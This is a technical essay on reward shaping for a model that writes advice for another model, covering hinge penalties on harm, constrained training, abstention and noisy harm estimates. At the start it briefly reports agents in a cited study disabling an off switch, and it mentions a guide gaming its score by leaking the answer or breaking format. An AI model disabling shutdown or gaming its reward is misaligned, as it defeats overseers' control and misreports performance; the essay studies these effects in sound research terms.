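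The truncated penalties did worse in another world, where an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the task early. When both kinds of penalty used the same baseline, agents with truncated penalties disabled the switch and agents with absolute penalties didn't. This is probably because disabling the switch increases what an agent can do, and truncated penalties apply only to decreases.

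A hinge on the task score also fails to penalize a guide that writes out the answer, because doing so raises the score. Lingam and colleagues deal with this separately, using a judge model to rate each piece of advice. The rating falls to zero if the advice contains the final answer.

### The hinge, and what it leaves unchanged

With the hinge, gentle advice overtakes assertive advice at κ = 0.5, and no advice overtakes assertive advice at κ = 1. Gentle advice stays ahead of no advice however large κ becomes, because it never lowers a score. Lingam and colleagues say they chose this shape to discourage accuracy-reducing advice without suppressing helpful advice.

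The hinge doesn't change which advice is best for any single prompt, because the reward rises with q on both sides of p. At every κ, including zero, gentle advice is best on easy prompts and assertive advice is best on hard ones. A guide that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would choose accordingly, with an accuracy of 0.84 and no harm. Rewarding q alone already makes that the best policy, so the penalty would add nothing.

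The hinge also can't prevent harm on a prompt where every piece of advice does harm. If the guide can choose only between advice that lowers the score by 0.1 and advice that lowers it by 0.2, the hinge favours the first, as q alone does. The guide can avoid the harm only if it has the option of giving no advice.

The penalty makes a difference when the guide can't do its best on every prompt at once. All its advice comes from the same weights, so training that makes it bolder on hard prompts may also make it bolder on easy ones. κ then sets how much success on hard prompts it takes to justify a loss on easy ones. (GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt's group, which complicates this trade.)

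A similar trade can arise within one prompt if the guide can't distinguish its good advice from its bad. Take the earlier guide whose advice turns a score of 0.5 into 0.8 or 0.2 equally often. Its average harm is 0.15, so its average reward under the hinge is 0.5 − 0.15κ. Saying nothing earns 0.5, which is higher for any positive κ. If the reward were q alone, both options would average 0.5.

The penalty can also matter on a single prompt when the reward has other terms. In Lingam and colleagues' method, advice in the right format earns the task score, a small fixed bonus and a weighted rating from the judge, minus the hinge penalty. Suppose the score without advice, p, is 0.7 and the judge's rating has a weight of 0.2. Plain advice keeps the score at 0.70 and gets a rating of 0.4, for a total of 0.78 before the fixed bonus. More impressive advice lowers the score to 0.65 but gets a rating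 of 0.9, so its total is 0.83 before the bonus and penalty. The penalty subtracts 0.05κ from that total, so the plain advice gets the higher reward once the penalty weight κ exceeds 1.

### How much harm should cost

The hinge reward can be written as p + gain − (1 + κ) × loss, where the gain is how far the advice raises the score and the loss is how far it lowers it. A point lost cancels one point gained at κ = 0 and three at κ = 2. A guide therefore beats no advice only if its total gain is more than 1 + κ times its total loss. In the example, assertive advice gains 0.08 on average and loses 0.04, a ratio of 2, so it breaks even at κ = 1.

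Break-even weights for real guides vary widely. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer questions about images. Their percentages imply that, on 1,145 test questions, the hints repaired 123 of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers and spoiled 54, which gives a break-even κ of 1.28. For Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model not used in training, the hints repaired 39 answers and spoiled 32, which gives a break-even κ of 0.22. Accuracy rose for both models, but a developer who set κ to 1 would use the hints only with Haiku. The true break-even weights are probably somewhat higher, because chance differences between runs add about equally to both counts and pull their ratio towards one.

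Choosing κ therefore means deciding how many repaired answers make up for one spoiled answer. High stakes are a reason to improve accuracy, but on their own they are no reason to weigh harm more heavily than repair. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran a game in which paid workers labelled objects with help from an AI. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and doing the work oneself earned nothing. Although a wrong answer cost four times what a right one earned, for a worker who accepts everything, turning a right answer wrong costs 20 cents and turning a wrong answer right gains the same amount.

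The balance changes when people learn where they can trust a system. With the same payoffs, suppose a worker accepts the AI's answers on easy objects and labels the hard ones personally. A spoiled easy answer still costs 20 cents. A repaired hard answer gains at most 4 cents, and nothing until the worker starts accepting the AI's answers on hard objects. Harm then costs at least five times what repair gains, which corresponds to κ = 4 or more.

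The experiment supports this reasoning. Halfway through 150 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced errors where the AI had been reliable, teams earned less than teams whose AI stayed at 80%. Performance stabilised again as workers learned the new pattern, so part of the loss was temporary. Adding a guide to a product that people already use is much like making this update. If users have never seen the unguided model, they have no habits for the guide to disrupt, and the case for a large κ is weaker.

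A developer who can't quantify this trade-off can train several guides with different weights and compare the results. Bansal and colleagues did this with classifiers that predicted reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, varying the weight of an added loss for errors on cases the old classifier had got right. At first, they could reduce these new errors with little loss of accuracy, but further reductions lowered accuracy much more. If guides follow the same pattern, a sensible κ is near the point where accuracy starts to drop quickly.

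One way to choose κ is to fix an acceptable level of harm in advance, then pick the most accurate guide that stays below it on prompts kept out of training. Accuracy alone can't decide the choice, because κ = 0 already aims for the highest accuracy, and penalised rewards can't be compared, because each κ defines a different reward. Krakovna and colleagues similarly used a separate performance measure, which was hidden from the agent and covered both the task and safety, to pick the best of eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty. Lingam and colleagues give no value for κ, so a search can't start from theirs.

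The mix of training prompts affects the trade-off between gains and losses as much as κ does. In about 71% of Hou and colleagues' training prompts, all three models they trained against answered correctly without a hint. They reduced this share to 50%, after trying shares from 30% to 70%, so that training would include enough errors for the guide to repair. If the developer in the running example did the same and trained on equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, assertive advice would gain 0.2 on average and lose 0.025. Gentle advice would then overtake it at κ = 5 instead of 0.5. To compensate, the developer has to either raise κ or weight the prompts back to their real frequencies.

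### Rewards given as a table of outcomes

Hou and colleagues' reward compares answers with and without the hint, but it isn't a hinge. It assigns a number to each outcome:

| | Right with hint | Wrong with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right without hint | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong without hint | +1 | −0.5 |

Training compares hints for the same prompt, so the result without a hint is fixed. If the model was right without a hint, the reward for a good hint is 1 higher than for a bad one. If it was wrong, the difference is 1.5. The reward therefore gives repairs one and a half times the weight of avoided harm, even though the penalty for harm seems twice as large as the penalty for a failed repair. A hinge gives avoided harm the greater weight.

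Hou and colleagues chose −0.5 over −1 for failed repairs to limit harm. They argue that with −1, the guide becomes more assertive on hard prompts, where only assertive hints occasionally succeed, and that this habit spreads to prompts the model already answers correctly. The arithmetic is consistent with the direction of this effect, because −1 would make a repair worth 2. However, a value of 0 would reduce the pressure to be assertive even further and give repair and harm equal weight. They chose −0.5 after a small sweep on validation data and report that the harm rate behaved similarly at nearby values.

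To get the hinge from such a table, a developer would leave the top row's first entry at 0, change the −1 to −(1 + κ), and set the bottom row to +1 and 0. With κ = 1, advice that turns a right answer wrong scores −2, and advice that turns a wrong answer right scores +1. The table matches the hinge exactly only if the downstream model always gives the same result without advice.

### Margins, squares and caps

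A tolerance margin m leaves small losses out of the penalty, which becomes κ × max(0, p − q − m). In the running example, a margin of 0.02 raises the weight above which gentle advice scores higher than assertive advice from 0.5 to 0.83. A margin of 0.05 removes the penalty on assertive advice, which then scores higher at every κ. Small losses still reduce the guide's reward by lowering q, but the guide can incur them on every easy prompt, and together they reduce overall accuracy by four points. The margin is best kept below any loss the developer would mind seeing on every prompt.

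Squaring the loss, so that the penalty is κ × max(0, p − q)², penalizes concentrated harm more heavily. One drop of 0.5 incurs ten times the penalty of ten drops of 0.05, whereas the ordinary hinge penalizes them equally. The drawback is that widespread small losses incur little penalty. Assertive advice would keep its lead over gentle advice until κ = 10. If the aim is to limit the number of right answers lost, the ordinary hinge is the better measure, because ten drops of 0.05 lose as many answers on average as one of 0.5. Squaring is appropriate if a complete failure on one prompt is worse than a slight loss of reliability on ten.

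A cap stops the penalty from growing beyond a certain loss. This limits the damage when a faulty score, such as one from a wrong answer key, makes sound advice look disastrous. Past the cap, the slope falls back to 1, so training pushes the guide less strongly to turn terrible advice into merely bad advice.

A cap can also close a loophole in Lingam and colleagues' reward, which gives exactly zero to advice in the wrong format. Suppose p is 1, the best advice the guide can find gives q = 0.2, and κ is 2. The task score minus the penalty is 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4. Unless the bonuses add at least 1.4, the guide scores higher by breaking the format. Capping the penalty at the task score keeps correctly formatted advice from scoring below zero.

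A penalty can also be one-sided when it multiplies the reward instead of being subtracted from it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write hints that help a second model learn, with the aim that the second model will later manage without them. It multiplies the reward for a hint by exp(−max(reliance, 0)/T), where reliance measures how much more likely the second model's correct solutions are with the hint than without it, and T sets how quickly the reward shrinks as reliance grows. When reliance is negative, the multiplier is 1, so the hint earns no bonus.

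A guide's reward could take the same form, as q × exp(−max(0, p − q)/T). In the running example, gentle advice earns more than assertive advice once T falls below about 1.7. But this version fails if the developer replaces q with the result of a single right-or-wrong run. A wrong answer then earns zero whatever the penalty, so harmful advice earns the same as advice that merely failed to help. Subtracting the hinge penalty instead gives harmful advice a lower reward.

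### Evidence from model updates

Developers of image classifiers have used one-sided penalties for years, because a new version of a model can make mistakes that the old one didn't. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these mistakes negative flips and reports them as a share of all test images. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, two copies of the same network trained from different random starting points both reached 78.3% accuracy but gave different predictions on 10.4% of the images.

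Yan and colleagues' simplest remedy resembles the hinge. It multiplies the training loss by 1 + λ on every image the old model classified correctly and leaves it unchanged on the rest. On ImageNet, negative flips fell only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, they rose from 7.77% to 11.07%, and the overall error rate rose by more than four points. The researchers found it hard to choose a λ that preserved the old model's correct classifications without making the network memorise its training images.

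Training the new model to produce outputs close to the old model's, especially on images the old model had classified correctly, worked much better. Negative flips fell to 2.35% on ImageNet and 2.71% on iNaturalist, while the error rate rose by less than one percentage point on each. A guide's developer can't copy this method directly, since the downstream model is frozen and often closed. But the simpler remedy's failure suggests that weighting harm more heavily during training may not reduce harm on new prompts.

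Later work hasn't removed the need for tuning. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the old model's successes by preserving its margins, meaning how much it favoured one class over others, and reports that the result depends on tuning how strongly they are preserved. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions, and limits the rate of new errors instead of penalizing them.

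## Limiting harm with constraints or by withholding advice

With a penalty, the developer chooses how much weight to give harm, and the amount of harm the guide does depends on the result of training. A constraint lets the developer set a limit on harm directly, and training adjusts the weight to keep the guide within that limit.

The same harm weight can lead to different amounts of harm. In Li, Wu and Shi's test on HIV data, a weight of 5 led to an estimated harm rate of 0.081, 0.109 or 0.113, depending on the correlation they assumed between outcomes. A clinic that had promised a rate of at most 0.1 would have met that limit under only one of the three assumptions.

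### Which quantity to limit

In the running example, assertive advice lowers accuracy by 0.05 on the easy 80% of prompts and raises it by 0.40 on the hard 20%. Whether it satisfies a constraint depends on what the constraint limits:

| Constraint | Result for assertive advice | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of q − p is at least 0 | +0.04 | Yes |
| Average of max(0, p − q) is at most 0.02 | 0.04 | No |
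| Average of q − p is at least 0 in each group (easy, hard) | −0.05 and +0.40 | No |
| q is at least p on every prompt | −0.05 on each easy prompt | No |

Gentle advice, which never lowers a score, satisfies all four.

The constraint on the average score gap adds little, because training the guide with q as its reward already optimizes for the highest average. The constraint matters only if the reward has other terms, such as a judge's rating, that could lead training to reduce accuracy.

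A limit on average harm prevents gains on hard prompts from cancelling losses on easy ones. A limit of zero is the same as requiring q ≥ p on every prompt, since harm is never negative. A higher limit doesn't control how the harm is spread across prompts, so an average of 0.04 can come from a loss of 0.05 on 80% of prompts or a loss of 0.8 on 5% of them.

How well group constraints work depends on how the developer groups the prompts. If the developer groups them by subject, and every subject has the same mix of easy and hard prompts, assertive advice satisfies the constraint in every group.

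### Finding the price with a Lagrange multiplier

Suppose the limit on average harm is 0.02 and the guide can mix its two styles at random. If it writes assertively a share w of the time, its accuracy is 0.78 + 0.02w and its average harm is 0.04w. Within the limit, accuracy is highest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.79. Raising the limit by 0.01 would raise accuracy by 0.005, a rate of 0.5 units of accuracy per unit of harm. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ.

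It is also the penalty weight above which gentle advice earns more than assertive advice under the hinge. At exactly that weight, every mix of the two earns the same, so no fixed κ makes the half-and-half guide the single best choice. Li, Wu and Shi report that the best policy for any penalty weight is also the best policy for some limit on harm, but this example shows that the reverse doesn't always hold.

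A developer doesn't know λ in advance, so the training code adjusts it along the way:

1. The guide writes advice for a batch of prompts, and the code estimates the downstream model's scores with and without it.
2. The code averages the harm, max(0, p − q), over the batch.
3. It updates the guide using the reward q − λ × max(0, p − q).
4. It adds η × (average harm − limit) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.
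5. It repeats these steps with a new batch.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 5. An assertive guide exceeds the limit by 0.02, so λ rises by 0.1 per round. After six rounds λ reaches 0.6, and gentle advice earns more reward. If the guide switched styles immediately, its harm would drop to zero and λ would fall by 0.1 per round until assertive advice earned more reward again. The guide would keep switching between the two styles. Its average harm over training might be near the limit, but the developer releases a single version, which could be assertive. It is therefore safer to save several versions, measure each one's harm on new prompts and release the most accurate one within the limit.

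Real guides change gradually, which dampens the swings but doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe multiplier methods as hard to use because they are sensitive to the starting point and to how fast the multiplier changes.

The method also fails if the harm estimates are too high. If the code estimates p and q from a single run each, chance alone can push the measured harm above the limit, and λ then keeps rising even if the advice is harmless. Capping λ limits the damage, but fixing the problem requires better estimates of p and q.

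A constraint on every prompt needs a separate multiplier for each prompt. With 20 passes over the training set, as in Asawa and colleagues' cost example, each multiplier gets only 20 updates, and none of them applies to a prompt outside the training set. A network that predicts the multiplier from the prompt could cover new prompts. However, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for simulated driving, describes such networks as unstable and prone to oscillation, and offers a single fixed weight as an alternative.

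### When a fixed weight enforces a limit

A penalty with a fixed weight can enforce a limit exactly if it applies only above the limit. Zhang and colleagues subtract κ × max(0, average cost − limit) from the objective. They prove that this penalty is exact, meaning that the best policies are the same as under the constraint, if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.

Applied to a guide, their objective is the average of q minus κ × max(0, average harm − 0.02). In the example, any κ above 0.5 makes the half-and-half guide the best. Up to the limit, more assertive advice raises accuracy without a penalty. Beyond it, each extra 0.01 of harm raises accuracy by 0.005 and the penalty by 0.01κ. At κ = 0.5 the gain and the penalty cancel, and guides that break the limit tie with the best one, so κ should be slightly above the multiplier. Squaring the excess harm doesn't work as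 well, because small excesses then add almost nothing to the penalty. The best guide's harm would exceed the limit by 0.25/κ, which at κ = 100 gives 0.0225 instead of 0.02.

Keeping the penalty flat below the harm limit also matters, because a guide rewarded for staying further below it might give up useful advice. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty that keeps rewarding policies for staying further inside the limit can outweigh the task reward, producing policies so cautious that they never reach the goal.

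The hinge in a guide's reward penalizes each piece of advice that does any harm. It is therefore an exact penalty for the strictest constraint, that no advice may lower the expected score. In the example, any κ above 0.5 makes harmless advice the best choice. But ruling out small harms can take a much larger κ. If assertive advice lowered the score on easy prompts by only 0.001, κ would have to exceed 74 before gentle advice earned more. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), which constrains every situation an agent can encounter, notes that the multiplier can tend to infinity in the most dangerous ones.

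These guarantees are weaker in practice. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training a neural network may not find. The network may also be unable to mix styles in the right proportion. If the guide in the example has to pick one style and the limit is 0.02, κ has to exceed 1 rather than 0.5 for the guide to choose gentle advice.

The developer also doesn't know how large κ needs to be, and can't simply make it very large, because a large κ magnifies errors in the harm estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to κ. This error arises because the method evaluates a new policy on the situations the previous policy reached, so it affects guides that advise repeatedly during a task but not guides that advise once per prompt. Zhang and colleagues either raise κ gradually up to a cap or rescale the training signal so that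 one value of κ suits different tasks, and they report stable training over a wide range of values. Their experiments used simulated agents, including one that gathers apples while avoiding bombs, so they don't show how well the method works for advice between language models.

The fixed hinge penalty that Lingam and colleagues call a "do-no-harm" constraint is looser than a true constraint. They set no limit on harm and describe no rule for raising κ when the guide does too much harm. With κ = 0.3 in the running example, the best guide would still lower accuracy on four prompts out of five. Even if κ were large enough to change that, the penalty would apply only to the training prompts, and a high rating from the judge could still make up for some harm. Giving users a guarantee therefore requires testing the finished guide.

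### Accepting a guide only with statistical confidence

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed methods that replace an existing policy only if the data show that the new one is very unlikely to be worse. In Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable risk of error, δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to search for a promising policy, then tests that policy once on the rest. It returns the policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The algorithm keeps the test data separate from the search because testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either one that passed could double the risk of error.

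Thomas and colleagues estimate the new policy's performance from records of older policies. The developer of a guide can run the new guide directly, but may still need a lot of data. In Tank and Nama's spreadsheet test, skills raised the pass rate by one percentage point over 392 tasks. The 95% lower confidence bound on that gain is about −2.9 points, so the skills would fail a test that required them to be no worse than having no skills. With the same rates of repair and harm, the bound would reach zero only at about 5,700 tasks. A ten-point gain with similar variation would need about 60 tasks.

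Repeated testing adds to the risk. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy in k rounds to k × δ. If a developer tests 20 versions of a guide at δ = 5%, the bound is 100%, so there is no guarantee. Testing each version at 0.25% restores an overall bound of 5% but requires more data per test.

Such a test usually protects only the average, so assertive advice would pass it with enough data. To protect easy prompts, the developer has to test them separately or put a confidence bound on average harm.

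*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an algorithm that limits where a new policy can differ from the old one, rather than accepting or rejecting the new policy as a whole. Where the data contain too few examples of an action in a given situation, the algorithm copies the old policy's probability of taking that action, and it optimises freely everywhere else. With high probability, the new policy is at most a chosen margin worse than the old one. A guidance model using this approach would give no advice on types of prompt that the developer has rarely tested.

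A formal guarantee needs far more examples than researchers require in practice. With 100 types of prompt, a choice between advising and not advising, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 250,000 examples of each combination of prompt type and choice. Much of that number comes from allowing for unknown transitions between situations, which a one-answer task doesn't have. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. At such a low threshold, the evidence of safety comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

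A firm may also want to learn while it serves users. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to try new website designs without its total revenue ever falling more than 10% below usual. The algorithm tries a new design only if the total would stay above this limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise uses the default. If the default is an unguided model and the limit is 10%, nine unguided answers build up enough margin to allow one guided answer that is certain to fail. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to defaults that vary with the situation. Both methods apply the limit to the running total, so gains for some users can offset harm to others.

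Finding some improvement takes less data than finding the best policy. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, study policies that can abstain and fall back on a baseline, which for a guide means giving no advice. When a treatment makes almost no difference to some group, learning whether it helps takes a great deal of data, but a policy can abstain for that group and still improve on the baseline.

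### Letting the guide stay silent

The simplest way to let the guide withhold advice is to give it an explicit "no advice" option. When the guide chooses this option, the code sends the downstream model only the original prompt, without the instruction that normally introduces the advice, so q equals p and harm is zero. During training, the code should set the score gap for this option to exactly zero rather than run the model again, because random variation between runs could make withholding advice look harmful.

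If the guide can tell which prompts its advice will help, the option to withhold advice makes the penalty unnecessary, because rewarding q alone favours silence wherever advice would do harm.

The penalty determines how confident the guide must be that a prompt is hard before it gives assertive advice. In the running example with no penalty, assertive advice is better than no advice when the prompt has more than an 11% chance of being hard. This threshold rises to 20% at κ = 1 and 33% at κ = 3. If κ is too high, the guide withholds advice on many prompts where it could have helped.

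Some recent systems can withhold advice. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a controller decides at certain points in a task whether to consult an advisor model. If it decides not to, the work continues unchanged. In one example from *AdviSD* (2026), a trained advisor gives six recommendations and abstains seven times over 13 responses from the model it advises. This shows that the advisor can be selective, but not that abstaining prevented harm. On long tasks, abstaining also can't undo earlier advice, which remains in the advised model's history. Hou and colleagues' hint generator can't abstain, because every hint must contain one to three items.

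Withholding advice can have side effects when the recipient is a person. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that withholding bad advice helps only if people remain receptive to the advice they do get. A frozen model with no memory between prompts can't become less likely to follow advice because earlier advice was withheld.

### Predicting when the downstream model will fail

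Another option is to train a separate predictor and call the guide only when the downstream model seems likely to fail. Hou and colleagues trained one on a small model's internal representation of each image and question, together with 22 measures of that model's uncertainty. Given one question that a larger model had got wrong and one it hadn't, the predictor rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Most of its warnings were false alarms, though. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, it caught 76% of the failures, but only 41% of the questions it flagged were failures.

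Even a predictor like this could remove much of the harm. If the model fails on a fifth of questions, the guide would advise on 76% of the failures but only 27% of the other questions. Assuming repairs and harm are spread evenly within each group, Hou and colleagues' hints for Haiku would repair about 93 answers instead of 123 and spoil about 15 instead of 54, raising the net gain from 69 answers to 79. The reduction in harm would probably be smaller in practice, because hints are more likely to spoil shaky answers, which the predictor is also more likely to flag.

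The predictor takes little compute to run, but training it requires many scored answers from the downstream model, and it can become out of date when that model changes. It also predicts whether the model will fail, not whether advice would help. Advice is wasted, though harmless, on a question that the model will fail whatever the guide writes. Predicting the difference between the model's scores with and without advice would be more useful, but would require runs with advice and new training data whenever the guide changes.

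### Falling back to the unguided answer

The developer can also run the downstream model with and without advice and choose between the two answers, which doubles the number of calls to that model. Asawa and colleagues' draft-and-revise version also doubles the calls in use, although in training they can generate the drafts once and store them. Having a draft doesn't by itself prevent advice from making the answer worse, as happened with the untrained guide on tax returns.

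A fallback works best when something can check the answers, such as a complete set of tests for a piece of code. If the check is always right, the user gets a correct answer whenever either the guided or the unguided run produces one, so advice can't do harm. Assuming the runs are independent, this pair would succeed on 98.5% of easy prompts with assertive advice, slightly below the 99% for two unguided runs. The pair would succeed on 68% of hard prompts, compared with 36% for two unguided runs.

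Choosing between the runs with and without advice can do harm if there is no reliable way to check which is correct. On easy prompts, only one of the two runs is correct 22% of the time, and the selector has to pick it in at least 61% of those cases to match the unguided model. A selector with that minimum accuracy would score 46% on hard prompts, compared with 60% for always following the advice.

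A penalty for harm is counterproductive when the check is reliable and the firm can afford to run the model both with and without advice. Bad advice then does not harm the user, because the unguided answer is still available, so the guide should offer riskier advice that might help more. The developer can reward the guide for the final answer after selection, which gives it credit only for solving prompts that the unguided run failed.

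## Estimating harm from a limited number of runs

All the penalties and limits described so far depend on p and q, the downstream model's expected scores without and with advice. A developer can only estimate these from a limited number of runs, so the estimates are noisy. This matters less when the reward is the task score alone, because chance errors cancel out over many training steps. They don't cancel with a hinge, because the guide is penalized when the guided score falls by chance but gets no offsetting credit when it rises by chance.

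### How chance shows up as harm

If the downstream model gets a prompt right half the time with or without the advice, comparing one run of each will still appear to show harm a quarter of the time. The guide then incurs an average penalty of 0.25κ for advice that has no effect.

For any right-or-wrong task with one independent run each way, the expected measured harm is the chance that the unguided run succeeds and the guided run fails:

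expected measured harm = p × (1 − q).

The true harm is max(0, p − q). Subtracting it from the expected measured harm leaves min(p, q) × (1 − max(p, q)), the part due to chance. This part is largest when p and q are both 0.5, and it is zero when either is 0 or 1. If advice lowers the score on a prompt from p = 0.9 to q = 0.85, the true harm is 0.05 but the expected measured harm is 0.135.

Averaging several runs with advice and several without before taking the difference reduces the error, but slowly. For advice with no effect at p = 0.5, the average penalty is about 0.098κ with 8 runs on each side and 0.05κ with 32. It is roughly 0.28κ divided by the square root of the number of runs on each side, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Reducing it to 0.01κ would take about 800 on each side.

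### Why single runs remove the hinge

With one run each way, the expected reward is q − κp(1 − q), which can be rewritten as

q × (1 + κp) − κp.

For a given prompt, p and κ are fixed, so this is a straight line in q, without the hinge's bend at q = p. If p is 0.9, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 earns as much extra reward as raising it from 0.85 to 0.9, although only the second change reduces harm. The penalty still gives more weight to prompts that the downstream model usually gets right. This is much like Yan and colleagues' simplest remedy for image classifiers, which gave extra weight to images the old model had classified correctly.

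Measuring only the baseline precisely doesn't restore the hinge. Suppose the developer knows p exactly but runs the model only once with each piece of advice. A right answer scores 1, which can't be below p, so it incurs no penalty. A wrong answer scores 0 and incurs a penalty of κp. Since wrong answers occur with probability 1 − q, the expected penalty is again κp(1 − q). Knowing p exactly reduces the variance of individual penalties (by two thirds at p = q = 0.5) but doesn't change their average. The expected penalty is also the same if the guided score is exact and the baseline comes from a single run. To recover the hinge, the developer has to average both scores over multiple runs before comparing them.

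Lingam and colleagues define their penalty correctly, as a difference between expected scores. They sampled eight pieces of advice per prompt but don't report how many times they ran the downstream model for each piece. If they ran it once and its answers varied, their penalty was linear in the downstream model's score and only reweighted the prompts.

### The easy and hard prompts again

The example with assertive and gentle advice shows how much this can change the outcome. The table gives the average measured harm and the penalty weights at which one option overtakes another. "No advice" appears twice because the developer can either measure its harm by rerunning the model or set it to zero.

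| Runs on each side | Measured harm, assertive | Measured harm, gentle | Gentle overtakes assertive | No advice, rerun, overtakes assertive | No advice, set to zero, overtakes gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.100 | κ = 0.83 | κ = 2.0 | κ = 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.072 | 0.053 | κ = 1.0 | κ = 3.0 | κ = 0.38 |
| 32 | 0.051 | 0.026 | κ = 0.80 | κ = 2.1 | κ = 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 0 | κ = 0.50 | κ = 1.0 | never |

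A developer who estimated harm from single runs and chose κ = 0.7 to favour gentle advice would get assertive advice instead. Using eight runs makes this error worse, because the difference in measured harm between the two styles shrinks, although each measurement gets closer to the truth. On easy prompts, the penalty grows by 0.9κ per unit of lost score with a single run, close to the correct rate of κ. With eight runs, random variation is still larger than a true loss of 0.05, and the penalty grows by only about 0.7κ. The κ thresholds for choosing between the styles become more accurate once there are enough runs to distinguish a loss of 0.05 from chance.

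The last column shows a different danger, which comes from setting the harm of silence to exactly zero. This is sensible when the harm of advice is well measured, but with single runs it means that only advice is penalised for bad luck. With any κ above 0.2, the guide then learns to stay silent rather than give gentle advice, even though gentle advice never lowers a score. Until the estimates are good, it is safer to score silence with fresh runs as well.

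The same bias affects limits on harm, even with many runs. Gentle advice does no harm, but with 32 runs with advice and 32 without, its measured harm averages 0.026, which would exceed the limit of 0.02 used earlier.

### What repeated runs cost

For one prompt and eight pieces of advice, the numbers of calls to the downstream model are:

| | Calls with advice | Total with a shared baseline | Total with a separate baseline for each piece |
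|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run each | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 8 runs each | 64 | 72 | 128 |

A separate baseline for each piece of advice is mostly wasteful, since p is the same for all eight. But even with a shared baseline, going from one run to eight multiplies the number of calls by eight. With 200 prompts and 20 passes, as in Asawa and colleagues' example, the total rises from 36,000 to 288,000.

The developer can avoid most of the baseline calls by making eight unguided runs per prompt once, before training, and storing the results. This takes 1,600 calls instead of 32,000. It lowers the total only from 288,000 calls to 257,600, though, because most of the calls are for guided runs. For comparison, Hou and colleagues spent roughly $70 on about 150,000 calls, running each of three models three times on 17,056 questions.

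A stored baseline also repeats the same sampling error in every pass. If the true p is 0.5, eight runs will give an estimate of 0.75 or more about one time in seven. The guide would then receive a penalty of at least 0.25κ on that prompt in every pass, even if the advice had no effect and the guided score were exact. One solution is to add a fresh unguided run to the stored ones at each pass, which is valid as long as the downstream model stays frozen. This takes 4,000 more calls in the example and gives each prompt 20 more baseline runs by the end of training.

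There is some evidence that repeated runs are worth the extra compute. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the noise in benchmark results into noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from varying answers was usually larger. Between training checkpoints on a set of software issues, it was about six times as large. On HumanEval's 164 coding problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if only their overall scores are compared. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These comparisons were between models rather than between runs with and without advice, but random variation in the answers affects both in the same way.

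Theory suggests that estimating a hinge takes more data than estimating an ordinary average. *Sample Complexity of Sample Average Approximation for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (Hu, Chen and He, 2019) studies objectives that, like a hinge penalty, apply a nonlinear function to an average estimated separately for each case. The paper's comparison figures imply that halving the error takes four times as many samples for an ordinary average. With a nonlinear function, its upper bound on the number of samples needed grows sixteenfold, or eightfold if the function is smooth. A hinge has a corner, so it isn't smooth, but a squared hinge is, which is a small point in favour of squaring.

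Hu and colleagues also simulated different ways of dividing a fixed budget between more cases and more samples per case. When the noise within each case was large, logistic regression did best with a number of cases on the order of the square root of the budget. For 32,000 calls, that would mean about 180 pieces of advice with 180 runs each. Following this rule exactly would probably leave the guide with too few cases to learn much that applies to new prompts, but the result is still a reason to consider using fewer prompts with more runs each.

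### Ignoring small differences

A tolerance margin leaves small drops unpenalised, and with enough runs it removes much of the penalty that arises by chance. For advice with no effect at p = 0.5 and 8 runs on each side, a margin of 0.125 (one answer in eight) lowers the average penalty from 0.098κ to 0.048κ, and a margin of 0.25 lowers it to 0.020κ. Both margins are larger than the five-point loss that assertive advice causes on easy prompts, so they also leave much of the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent unpenalised. With one run on each side, a margin doesn't help, because every measured drop is exactly 1 and a margin of 0.25 just reduces each penalty by a quarter, the same as lowering κ.

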